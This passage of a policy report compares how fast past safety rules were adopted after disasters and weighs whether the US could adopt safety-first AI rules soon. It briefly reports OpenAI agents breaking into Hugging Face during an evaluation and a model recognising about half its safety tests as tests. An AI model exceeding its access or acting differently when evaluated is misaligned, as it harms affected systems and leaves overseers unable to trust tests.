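Other critics doubt that anyone can confirm what Anthropic has done. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the software practitioner's newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic also decides which research is exempt from the 14-day rule as safety work. Investors already knew about the delay because the company had disclosed it on 26 October in the prospectus for its share sale. The shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the essay.

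The prospectus makes the delay more credible, as the newsletter admits, because a false statement in it would carry legal risk. But it does not show that Anthropic gave up much by delaying. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, according to WPXI, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the plan.

Amodei proposes to address the problem of verification with embedded evaluators, whom he had called the key step for checking any promise to slow down. METR's access to Anthropic's data and staff suggests that this can work to some degree. Mowshowitz praises the commitment but reports that the companies have not given evaluators fully employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. In early December, his *AI #197* said only that OpenAI was allowing "at least some form" of embedded evaluators. If this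 pattern continues, the companies will have weakened their most important September pledge within three months, without withdrawing it.

Mowshowitz has the same doubt about the rest of the proposed law. The leading companies already test their models before release, so requiring tests would change little unless someone can act on a bad result. A careless company could also write a risk assessment that met the formal requirements. Amodei's proposal to let agencies block training would partly solve this problem, but only if Congress gave them that power and they were willing to use it.

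Critics in the industry fear the opposite outcome. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the whole plan fails if the regulator does. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI but none about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects such rules to favour established companies that can help write them and afford many lawyers.

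Amodei anticipates some of these concerns in the essay. His rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares most start-ups, and he asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Neither addresses the concern that a company could grow large enough to challenge the leaders and then need an agency's approval to train its next model. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they have followed the regulations, and Mowshowitz strongly agrees.

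Not all competitors have slowed down either. Constantin reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for its latest advance the day before Amodei's essay. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, a company that waits alone gives up much of its lead, and its example will restrain the others only if they choose to follow it.

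### Washington after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and will take control in January 2027. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, lists plans for independent testing of advanced models, clearer liability for harm, and protection from the electricity costs of data centres. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts intends to introduce the bills on testing and liability. Committee leaders will also be able to make executives testify under oath.

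Some politicians did not want to wait for the new Congress. In late November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios of growing doubts about whether the companies could safely release their most powerful models. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quotes several senators' reactions. Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the subject until next year. Mark Kelly of Arizona asked for independent examiners inside the companies immediately, and Bernie Sanders of Vermont asked for a halt to advanced AI development.

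Trump remains the main obstacle, because he can veto any bill. He has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules and argues that regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats could instead attach AI provisions to bills that Congress must pass each year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could also build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, and that legislation was more likely than people expected. Sanders thinks Trump might change his mind, according to *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026).

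In a September poll that AP cites, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In early December a new group called Irreplaceable launched an advertising campaign for a halt to all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

On 4 December, AP found no clear consensus on what a federal law should contain. The leading proposals included safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their own systems. Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. The White House's March legislative framework dealt mostly with other matters, such as protecting children and limiting electricity costs.

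Lawmakers had also not settled whether a federal law should override state laws. Amodei wants it mainly to set a minimum standard that states can exceed. Mowshowitz would accept a federal override on subjects like deepfakes and content labels. For frontier models, he would accept one only on the specific points that the federal law already covers. New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress begins its term.

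## What the fast cases had in common

The table lists the main rule changes, from the quickest response to the slowest. Where no accident or discovery prompted a change, the response time runs from an early proposal or announcement, given in brackets. A dash marks an interval with no clear start or end.

| Case | Warning period | Response time | Phase-in | Requirement | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
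| British cloning Act, 2001 | Almost 5 years | 19 days | None | No implanting of cloned embryos | Yes |
| Steamboat Act, 1838 | 21 years | 73 days | 3 months | Boiler inspections with no set test | A stricter Act replaced it in 1852 |
| White House AI accord, 2026 | 40 months | 11 weeks | – | Voluntary controls and audits | Too early to tell |
| US drug law, 1962 | 2½ years | 87 days | Over 20 years for drugs already on sale | Proof that drugs work | Yes |
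| German nuclear phase-out, 2011 | About 30 years | Under 4 months | Nearly 12 years | Closure of all reactors | Yes |
| US pathogen funding pause, 2014 | About 2½ years | About 4 months | None | No new federal money for some experiments | Ended after 38 months |
| Chernobyl conventions, 1986 | – | 5 months | 1 and 5 months | Warning other countries of accidents, arranging help | Yes |
| US drug law, 1938 | 4 years | 8 months | None for new drugs | Safety evidence before sale | Yes |
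| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), 1980 | 2 years, not public | 9 months | – | Inspection by other companies | Yes |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 8½ years | 9 months | 2 months | Nuclear tests only underground | Yes |
| US executive order on AI, 2023 | – | 11 months | – | Reports of training runs and safety tests | Revoked within 15 months |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | None public | 12 months | 5 months | State ownership | Congress split the commission, effective 1975 |
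| Gene-splicing pause, 1974 | 2 years, not public | 13 months | None | Deferral of two kinds of experiment | Rules replaced it after 7 months |
| Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | 22 years | 17 months | Up to 24 years | Double hulls | Yes |
| Japanese nuclear regulator, 2012 | – | 18 months | 10 months for new standards | Approval before restart | Partly relaxed in 2023 |
| NIH gene-splicing guidelines, 1976 | – | 23 months (from the pause) | None | Containment in federally funded laboratories | Most experiments exempt by 1981 |
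| Chinese law on edited embryos, 2020 | 3 years | 25 months | 2 months | No implanting of edited embryos | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Almost 11 years | 28 months | 11 years, later cut to 8 | Half as much CFC use | Yes, and tightened |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | – | 28 months (from Nixon's decision) | Almost 3 years | Disarmament without inspections | In force, but the Soviet Union cheated |
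| EU AI Act, 2024 | – | 39 months (from the proposal) | 3 years, now 4 | Duties that depend on risk | Partly postponed |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | – | Almost 6 years | Varies by country | Wider nuclear inspections | Yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | – | About 10 years (from the Irish proposal) | 20 months, over 7 years for some inspections | No new nuclear-armed states | Yes |

These response times make governments look faster than they were, because the trigger events are chosen in hindsight. The *Moselle* explosion counts as the trigger for the 1838 steamboat law because Congress acted after it. Congress did not act after the *Aetna* exploded in 1824, so that explosion counts as part of the warning period. The law took 22 years if measured from the first deadly explosion, in 1816.

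The length of the warning period is also a poor predictor of the speed of the response. Germany had argued about nuclear power for about thirty years and Congress had held hearings on drugs for less than three years, yet both passed a law within four months of the trigger.

### How long each instrument took

| Instrument | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary halt | About 1 month (bird flu research, 2012) | 13 months (gene splicing, 1974) |
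| Industry body | 9 months (INPO, 1980) | About 3 years (World Association of Nuclear Operators, 1989) |
| National law | 19 days (British cloning Act, 2001) | 25 months (Chinese law on edited embryos, 2020) |
| New agency, until it opened | 17 months (US Atomic Energy Commission, 1947) | 18 months (Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012) |
| Treaty without compulsory inspections | 5 months (Chernobyl conventions, 1986) | 8 years (Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994) |
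| Treaty with compulsory inspections | Just over 4 years (Treaty of Tlatelolco, 1967) | About 10 years (Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968) |

The upper ends of these ranges are too low, since they leave out the efforts that failed. Congress never passed a general ban on cloning babies or a statute on genetic engineering, and the Baruch Plan never became a treaty. Two of the rows are also based on only two cases each. The gap between the last two rows is more reliable, because negotiators repeatedly saved time by dropping inspections.

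A signed treaty still has to enter into force. KEI, a group that campaigns on intellectual property, compiled dates for 21 agreements mainly about other subjects. The 19 with usable dates took a median of 1.86 years from agreement to entry into force, and a mean of 3.42. The list wrongly dates the landmine treaty's entry into force to 2009 instead of 1999. Correcting this lowers the median to 1.81 years and the mean to 2.89.

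The number of ratifications required does not explain the differences well. The 1992 climate convention needed 50 and took less than two years, while a convention on underwater heritage needed 20 and took more than seven. The list is a poor guide to technology treaties because it mostly covers subjects such as culture, human rights and commercial law. Eight agreements on nuclear energy, weapons and ozone, from the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, took a median of about one year. These times exclude negotiation, which usually took longer.

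### Six possible causes of speed

Visible disasters preceded many of the responses that took less than a year. The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, for example, led Congress to pass a drug bill that had been stalled for four years. But a disaster is not sufficient for a fast response. The explosion of the *Helen McGregor* in 1830 led only to a research grant, and three huge oil spills in the late 1970s did not get the oil bill passed.

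Fast change does not require known victims. The biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974 were not responding to an accident. Governments asked for a protocol on CFCs before they knew about the ozone hole, and when they signed it, they could not name anyone the hole had harmed.

Most of the fast laws began with an existing text. The Senate had passed the steamboat bill three months before the *Moselle* exploded, Germany already had its 2002 phase-out law, and the IAEA had published guidelines on accident warnings before Chernobyl. *Lessons of Disaster* (Birkland, 2006) lists existing policy ideas as one of four conditions for turning awareness into new policy, along with media attention, importance to a large part of the public, and groups that campaign on the issue.

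A draft can also sit unused for a long time. The oil bill sat for fourteen years, and most of the categories in the 2026 American policy on dangerous pathogens had been in print since 2004. A draft can be useful even if it lacks the most important rule. Congress added the requirement for safety evidence to the drug bill only after the Elixir deaths, but legislators already had a bill to add it to.

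Having few parties helped when the parties themselves had to agree. Three governments settled the test ban in ten days, and 39 researchers could pause most of the disputed work on bird flu. But the Baruch Plan depended mainly on two governments and still failed. Small numbers may even make new laws less likely. In a study of five environmental disasters, the economist Matthew Kahn concluded that regulation grew least where there were few polluters, such as power plants, or where fines and social pressure could change companies' behaviour. *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), a UCLA summary of the study, contrasts nuclear plants with the country's many hazardous waste sites, for which Congress created Superfund after Love Canal.

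An existing agency or funder can act without waiting for a legislature. NIH's advisory committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended. Having authority allows an agency to act quickly but doesn't ensure that it will. The Coast Guard had authority over old tankers after 1990 but was slow to use it.

Affordable substitutes similarly made rules easier to accept but did not give anyone a reason to regulate. They made it easier for American regulators to ban CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. DuPont had identified workable but more expensive substitutes for other uses by 1980, yet governments did not agree on limits until 1987.

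Industry support mattered for INPO, which the power companies created themselves, and for the Montreal Protocol after DuPont changed its position in 1986. But the German parliament passed the 2011 nuclear phase-out in under four months despite opposition from power companies, which sued over it. Once the public is alarmed, companies have more influence over the content of a rule than over its timing. The rules they supported tended to leave them in charge of inspections or create a market for their new products.

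None of these conditions produced speed by itself. In the fastest cases, there was usually a text or working model already available and nobody both able and determined to block it. The second condition is close to a truism, but sponsors had some control over it. They often removed opposition by dropping the disputed part, as negotiators did with underground nuclear tests and British ministers did with cloning for research.

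### Natural disasters and policy

Researchers have also tried to count how often disasters lead to better rules. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covers 85 countries from 2007 to 2015. Governments had scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk, such as early warning and preparedness. The researchers measured how far these scores changed between the first and second halves of the period, then compared the changes with the number of natural disasters each country suffered in 2007–2011 and with the deaths, people affected and economic losses from those disasters.

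They divided each country's figures by its own long-term average, because an ordinary year in one country might be a catastrophe in another. About three-quarters of the countries reported progress. But countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters generally improved no more than the others, and often slightly less. This held after allowing for income, starting scores and the type of hazard, and whether the averages covered 10, 20, 30 or 40 years.

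Governments scored themselves, and countries that were already doing well had less room to improve. A larger problem for applying the study to technology governance is that the scores do not measure changes in the regulation of industry. Japan suffered economic losses more than three times its 30-year average, largely from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, and reported no change in policy, but in the same years it overhauled its nuclear regulation. The study shows only that disasters do not reliably improve planning for natural hazards.

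Some evidence suggests that severe disasters can also delay policy. *Defocusing disasters* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) models two opposing effects of disasters on laws to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. A disaster makes people more worried about the climate, but it also destroys wealth and forces the government to spend on rebuilding. If the damage is great enough, the second effect outweighs the first. The paper illustrates this with the storms that hit western Europe in 1990. Public concern rose most in the countries with the greatest damage relative to their economies, but the number of new climate laws grew least there. Luxembourg, the worst hit, was the only country in the comparison that did not adopt climate laws at a faster rate.

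They present this as an illustration, not a definitive test, and with so few countries, other differences could explain the result. The mechanism probably matters less for most technological accidents. The Three Mile Island accident ruined a reactor and cost its owner a great deal, but the government did not have to rebuild towns. An accident that destroyed towns might leave officials too busy with recovery to write new rules.

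The type of disaster also affects what people discuss afterwards. Birkland compared stories about hurricanes and earthquakes in the *New York Times* from January 1990 to October 2002. Only 13 of 376 hurricane stories appeared when no particular hurricane was in the news, compared with 210 of 345 earthquake stories. Many of those 210 discussed science or the risk of a future earthquake. Interest in earthquakes therefore lasted between disasters, when there was time to prepare proposals. This comparison covers one newspaper and measures attention, not laws. Galanis and colleagues cite Birkland's broader conclusion that man-made disasters prompt governments to learn more reliably than natural ones do.

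### Technological accidents and policy

*Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* (Kahn, 2007) is the closest statistical test of the link between technological disasters and new laws. Kahn examined 380 votes on environmental bills and amendments in the US House of Representatives between 1973 and 2002, taken from an environmental group's list of key votes. Fifteen came soon after Love Canal, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl or the *Exxon Valdez*. He compared each representative's votes on those fifteen with their votes on other environmental measures in the same year.

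On average, representatives were less likely to take the pro-environment side after a disaster. Liberal members from the Northeast were the most likely to shift toward it. Kahn argues that environmentalists use disasters to propose stronger measures, which moderates then reject. He stresses that the disasters did not reduce regulation overall.

The votes Kahn lists also differed sharply by industry. The pro-environment side won one of the seven votes that followed the two nuclear accidents, and lost a vote on a six-month moratorium on new construction permits by 254 to 135. It won seven of the eight votes that followed the chemical and oil disasters. One of those seven was on a requirement that companies report their emissions of dangerous chemicals, which passed by 212 to 211. Fifteen votes are too few to establish why the industries differed, but the pattern fits Kahn's point about the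 small number of nuclear plants.

The selection of votes probably exaggerates the disagreement. The environmental group's list included four disputed amendments to the oil-spill bill but not the final vote, which was 375 to 5. It also omitted a 350-to-10 vote to spend more on training nuclear inspectors after Three Mile Island. Congress could easily agree that something should pass and still be divided about how strict it should be.

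*Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) looked instead at reactor construction, using data from 31 countries between 1965 and 2009 to study the accidents at Lucens in Switzerland, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. It found that only Chernobyl reduced construction worldwide, and that in some regions the effect wore off after ten to thirty years. An earlier study by Matthew Fuhrmann had found a significant effect for Three Mile Island too. That accident's effect is hard to isolate because construction starts were already falling from 1977. Construction is also an imperfect measure of policy, because a company may abandon a reactor for financial reasons even when the rules have not changed.

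These findings differ partly because the studies measure different things. Nuclear accidents did not add many votes in the House for stricter nuclear rules, but *Do we need disasters to adopt more environmental policies?* found that such accidents were followed by more policies supporting renewable energy. Governments may find it easier to subsidise an alternative than to restrict an existing industry.

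Research on other technologies is thin. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), a collection of studies on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, describes responses ranging from cosmetic changes that hide inaction to tighter standards and reorganised agencies. The OECD's *Benefits of Regulation for Chemical Accident Prevention, Preparedness and Response* (2025) still called for a better understanding of what drives such regulation. No study covers enough technologies to give a reliable probability that an accident will lead to a new law.

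### Are fast rules weaker or shorter-lived?

Rules made quickly were often narrow, like the Chernobyl conventions and the British cloning Act. But the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 were passed quickly and were still demanding, so quick rules did not have to be narrow.

Several strict laws passed quickly because most of the cost came later. Governments responded fairly quickly to single-hulled tankers, German reactors and older American drugs, but phased in the rules over a decade or more.

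Some fast responses were weak. The steamboat law of 1838 passed quickly but had no measurable effect on explosions, unlike the slower Act of 1852. After Three Mile Island, a referendum in Sweden led to a decision to end nuclear power by 2010, but according to Csereklyei, the government then let new plants load fuel and allowed further construction.

How quickly a rule was adopted does not seem to predict whether it was later reversed. Among the responses that took less than a year, the drug laws, INPO and the test ban all lasted, but President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI. Some slower rules were also weakened. NIH loosened its guidelines on gene splicing within three years, and the EU postponed parts of its AI Act.

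The legal form of a rule appears to matter more, since executive orders, grant conditions and company policies can change without a legislature's vote. Birkland describes a similar case in disaster policy, Project Impact, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency created in 1997 to help communities prepare for disasters. The Bush administration ended it in 2001, and supporters in Congress failed to restore its funding. Birkland thinks the programme was easy to end partly because Congress had not required it and few local supporters defended it.

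Statutes are harder to reverse but not permanent. Germany extended the lives of its reactors in 2010, eight years after passing its first phase-out law. Finland stopped building reactors after Chernobyl and had begun again by 2005. Cost and public opposition can hold back construction for longer than a formal ban. The United States passed no law against new reactors after Three Mile Island, yet construction of a new one did not begin for about thirty years.

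### The effect of choosing famous cases

Many books and articles on disasters start with the best-known ones. A United Nations University study of industrial disasters describes its cases as a selection of the most widely publicised. Matejova, in *Silver Linings*, argues that major oil spills can force institutions to change. She supports this with the *Torrey Canyon*, Santa Barbara and *Exxon Valdez* spills, which are among the most influential in recent history, so her selection leaves out the large spills that changed nothing.

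The same bias affects the six causes. People notice a drafted bill after it becomes law but forget thousands of other drafts, so finding a draft behind most fast laws does not show that having one makes a fast law likely. A proper test would start with all serious accidents in several industries, record which conditions were present beforehand, and see where the rules changed.

It would also have to follow each case for a long time. Nohrstedt's *The transformative potential of disasters* describes four things that can happen after a disaster: policy changes immediately, interest fades after an initial burst, repeated emergencies leave no time for reform, or experience builds up until policy finally changes. A study that stopped after five years would count the steamboat explosions of the 1820s as having no effect, although they contributed to the laws of 1838 and 1852. But if a study follows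 cases for decades, almost any later law can look like a response to an earlier disaster.

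## Whether AI could move to safety-first rules within a year or two

In December 2026, no American law required frontier AI companies to show that a model was acceptably safe before they developed it further, used it internally or released it. Nobody can calculate from past cases how likely such a law is by the end of 2028, so people argue from individual precedents, mostly nuclear ones.

### Arguments from nuclear history

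David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, wants AI companies to copy INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspectorate. Writing in the L.A. Times in September 2026, he distinguishes regulation that learns about new risks from regulation that imposes binding rules with penalties. INPO does the first. A few American companies control most of frontier AI, so he thinks they could found a similar body and expand it later. Companies would hesitate to lend their best engineers or expose trade secrets, but he believes enough engineers worry about AI that the body could hire them directly. Victor sits on INPO's independent advisory board, so he may be inclined to favour its model.

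He is less sure that the companies will do it. He doubts that any AI incident so far is serious enough to prompt them. Industries that regulate themselves usually fear that the government will otherwise impose something worse, and he thinks Washington may no longer be able to make a credible threat. But delay has a downside, because more companies in more countries will reach the frontier.

Other writers expect a shock to make ambitious controls possible for a short time, as Hiroshima did in 1945. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on careers and global risks, applies this idea to the United States in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He thinks politicians' willingness to act could grow 10 or 100 times after another alarming incident. People drafting AI rules have so far tried to interfere with companies as little as possible, but he expects the public might welcome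 interference after a bad enough incident. He also expects that the typical legislator in the debate would then know much less about AI than those involved today, and guesses that better-informed groups would rally around a simple message, "ban superintelligence". He therefore wants people to draft good laws now.

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2025) think an AI agreement comparable to the Non-Proliferation Treaty is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability means and see a benefit in collective restraint. They argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from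 getting the bomb. Soviet policy on inspections fits their account, since the Soviet government began to support safeguards in 1963 largely because it feared West Germany.

Some people think nuclear history has little to teach about AI. The physicist Oh Se-jung, a former president of Seoul National University, points out that governments build nuclear weapons in large plants that others can watch, while private companies build AI in much smaller data centres. Boilers kept exploding after the Steamboat Act of 1852, but much less often, so accidents under regulation don't show that regulation is ineffective. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* makes this mistake when it argues that regulation and international cooperation would do little for AI safety because nuclear accidents happened despite both.

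### Drug approval as an alternative model

Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) proposes treating AI models like medicines, which companies can experiment with freely in the laboratory but must test before selling. However, a rule that covered only public release would not have prevented the most serious incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Drug regulation also begins before sale. Since 1962, American companies have had to notify the FDA before testing a new drug on people.

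Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes this kind of licensing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He argues that a general-purpose technology poses too many kinds of risk for one agency to handle, and that a licensing body would concentrate too much power and attract political pressure. He also thinks leaving AI alone is unlikely to work. A law limited to a few companies and a few dangers, as Amodei proposes, would answer much of the first objection, but an agency that can block a training run would still have the power Ball worries about.

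### What an analogy can establish

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that many use the comparison in ways that do not require the two technologies to be alike. Some borrow concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage AI infrastructure. Others study failures such as the Baruch Plan, or justify discussing new radical proposals by pointing out that governments have considered radical proposals before.

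The most optimistic works in the review deal with domestic safety rules. Wasil and colleagues recommend safety-first governance under the name "affirmative safety", which requires developers to show that certain risks stay below set limits.

None of these uses of nuclear history can show that a nuclear policy would work for AI, or how long it would take. The nuclear industry set up INPO, its own inspectorate, in nine months, but AI companies might not do the same. Hatz acknowledges that historians cannot rerun events to see what else might have happened. Her choice of works also favours the analogy, because she included only those that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI. Writers who thought the comparison useless were unlikely to appear.

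Asking which features of a technology made a form of control workable is more informative. Vermeer (2024) does this for nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*. He concludes that international governance like that of nuclear technology may suit AI that could cause widespread harm, takes large resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. The approach used for genetic engineering might suit AI that is dangerous but easily accessible, and the internet's looser governance might suit AI that poses little risk.

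### Few companies, but fierce competition

The small number of frontier AI companies supports Victor's proposal, but these companies compete for the same customers, investors and researchers. By contrast, when American power companies founded INPO in 1979, most of them sold electricity at regulated prices in their own territories, so they had little to gain from another company's delay.

Luisa Rodriguez argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that this competition defeats voluntary restraint even when every company would prefer to slow down. She reports that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. She also reports that OpenAI released its Astra model after outside testers said they could not determine whether it was safe, partly because it recognised about half of the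 tests as tests. An industry body with no power to delay a release could face the same problem, much as INPO could not get Peach Bottom's managers to act until the public regulator closed the plant.

Private ownership is a weaker objection. Control was easier in 1946 because the army already owned the bomb programme, but governments also regulated drugs, CFCs and electricity, which private companies produced. Oh's stronger point is that genetic engineering had little commercial value when scientists met at Asilomar, whereas AI companies would be restraining a business already worth enormous sums.

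### Chips and copies

Frontier AI partly meets Vermeer's conditions for nuclear-style control because it depends on advanced chips from a concentrated supply chain. Several works in Hatz's review therefore propose controlling chips much as treaties control uranium. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. But Baker, whose 2023 study Hatz cites, thinks governments could make verification about as manageable as in nuclear arms control if they focused on hardware and developed the methods in advance.

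The effect of a rule on chips depends on which uses it covers. METR, the nonprofit that examined Anthropic's data, is confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI models helping with research. Those models also run on chips, so a limit on all research computing would cover their work, but a rule based only on the size of a training run, like the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would not.

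A more serious difference from nuclear technology is that AI models can be copied. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who obtains them can run the model without paying to train it. In Vermeer's categories, a model could therefore go in a day from something only a few rich companies can make to something many people can use. Governments cannot recall copies once they spread, so the main checks have to come before release, and companies have to protect the weights until then. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies.

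### Rivalry with China

Neither the US nor the Chinese government supports a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins", while Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Oh describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The two countries might be safer if both held back, but each fears that the other would break an agreement and build a far more powerful model.

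Recent estimates suggest that the United States could hold back first without losing its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are about six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and ideas. For example, they can train their models on the outputs of American ones or copy methods that American companies have already tested. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new material to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American research would reduce the lead more but probably not eliminate it.

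Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing computing hardware. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and argues that this advantage will matter more as AI does more of the research. He says the argument could fail if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, or if American export controls broke down. These are estimates of something no country has tried. But if they are even roughly right, Congress could pass a domestic law without waiting for the agreement that Boudreaux and colleagues consider distant.

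### Votes and drafts

Hatz notes that the world has no consensus on AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. But American voters are less divided than their leaders. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five voters, and nearly 80 per cent of Republicans, want to keep safety rules even if development slows.

The new Democratic majorities can't turn that opinion into law on their own. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. Even if they all vote together, they will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republicans in the House. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get 60 votes in the Senate but doubts Congress could override a veto of strong rules. He expects more support for narrower measures,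 such as requiring companies to protect their model weights from theft before they train more powerful models.

Most laws that passed quickly began with an existing text. Legislators can copy reporting rules from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but they have less text to work from for licensing rules. Amodei's five principles describe what a law should achieve. Twelve days before he published them, Leicht wrote that slowing frontier AI development would eventually need bill text and more technical detail. Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at RAND, told Marketplace that now is the time to prepare.

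### Proposals for slowing down

Leicht distinguishes three ways to limit AI development: input limits restrict resources such as computing power, safety gates make companies meet a standard before they continue, and speed limits cap progress over a given period. He thinks a lasting system would combine all three in sequence. Only safety gates are safety-first governance, because a government could limit chips or speed without checking whether any particular model is safe.

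He also thinks Congress and the White House could soon be willing to act without a deal with China. He fears flawed methods, such as shutting down a company or two or banning new models. He argues that even people who want fast progress might therefore prefer an orderly slowdown.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published some of the most specific plans. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers four options. It recommends introducing them roughly in order from the simplest to the most demanding, and using only one of the middle two. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) develops the idea of limiting computing power.

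| Proposal | Rule | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, first option | No improvement of frontier models for a time | Whether all computing power goes to serving customers |
| Second option | At least 70 per cent of computing power for customers and 25 per cent for safety work, for example | The shares, and whether the company publishes its safety work |
| Third option | AI research may use only models that finished training some months ago, perhaps nine | Which models researchers use |
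| Fourth option | A ceiling on risk, for example 1 per cent a month of existential catastrophe | Outside assessors' estimates of the risk |
| Larsen and Dean | At most 15 per cent of computing power for making models more capable | Records of every computing job and its purpose |

Some of the numbers are much stricter than others. The second option would leave at most 5 per cent of a company's computing power for everything else, including training better models. The nine-month wait in the third is far longer than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests. The ceiling of 1 per cent a month is looser than it sounds, because risk at that level for a year would add up to about 11 per cent.

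Leicht warns that companies could easily get round input limits. To prevent this, Larsen and Dean propose that companies log all their computing, sort each job by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. In their example, a company devotes 64 per cent of its computing power to making models more capable, so capping that share at 15 per cent would cut the work by about three-quarters. They admit that safety research is hard to separate from research that makes models more capable, and that they are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

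Researchers disagree about how much preparation a slowdown needs. Lifland and colleagues say the government could order one immediately, with almost no set-up. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say their preferred version will be impossible without preparation now. They can both be right, because a government can order a halt quickly, but Fist and colleagues want it to intervene only when automated research passes a dangerous threshold. That requires officials who can measure whether research has passed the threshold and technology to verify what companies are doing. Fist and colleagues are also unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, partly because governments might do it badly.

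### How much time there is

METR's investigation is the best outside evidence on how fast a frontier company's models are improving. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, the 11-week study found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. People still direct the research, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

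The finding has important weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but has little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what was driving the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

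Among the faster forecasts, Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts AI that can fully improve itself less than a year away, though he lists several ways this could be wrong. Rodriguez reports that one of Anthropic's co-founders thinks such AI could arrive in 2027. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

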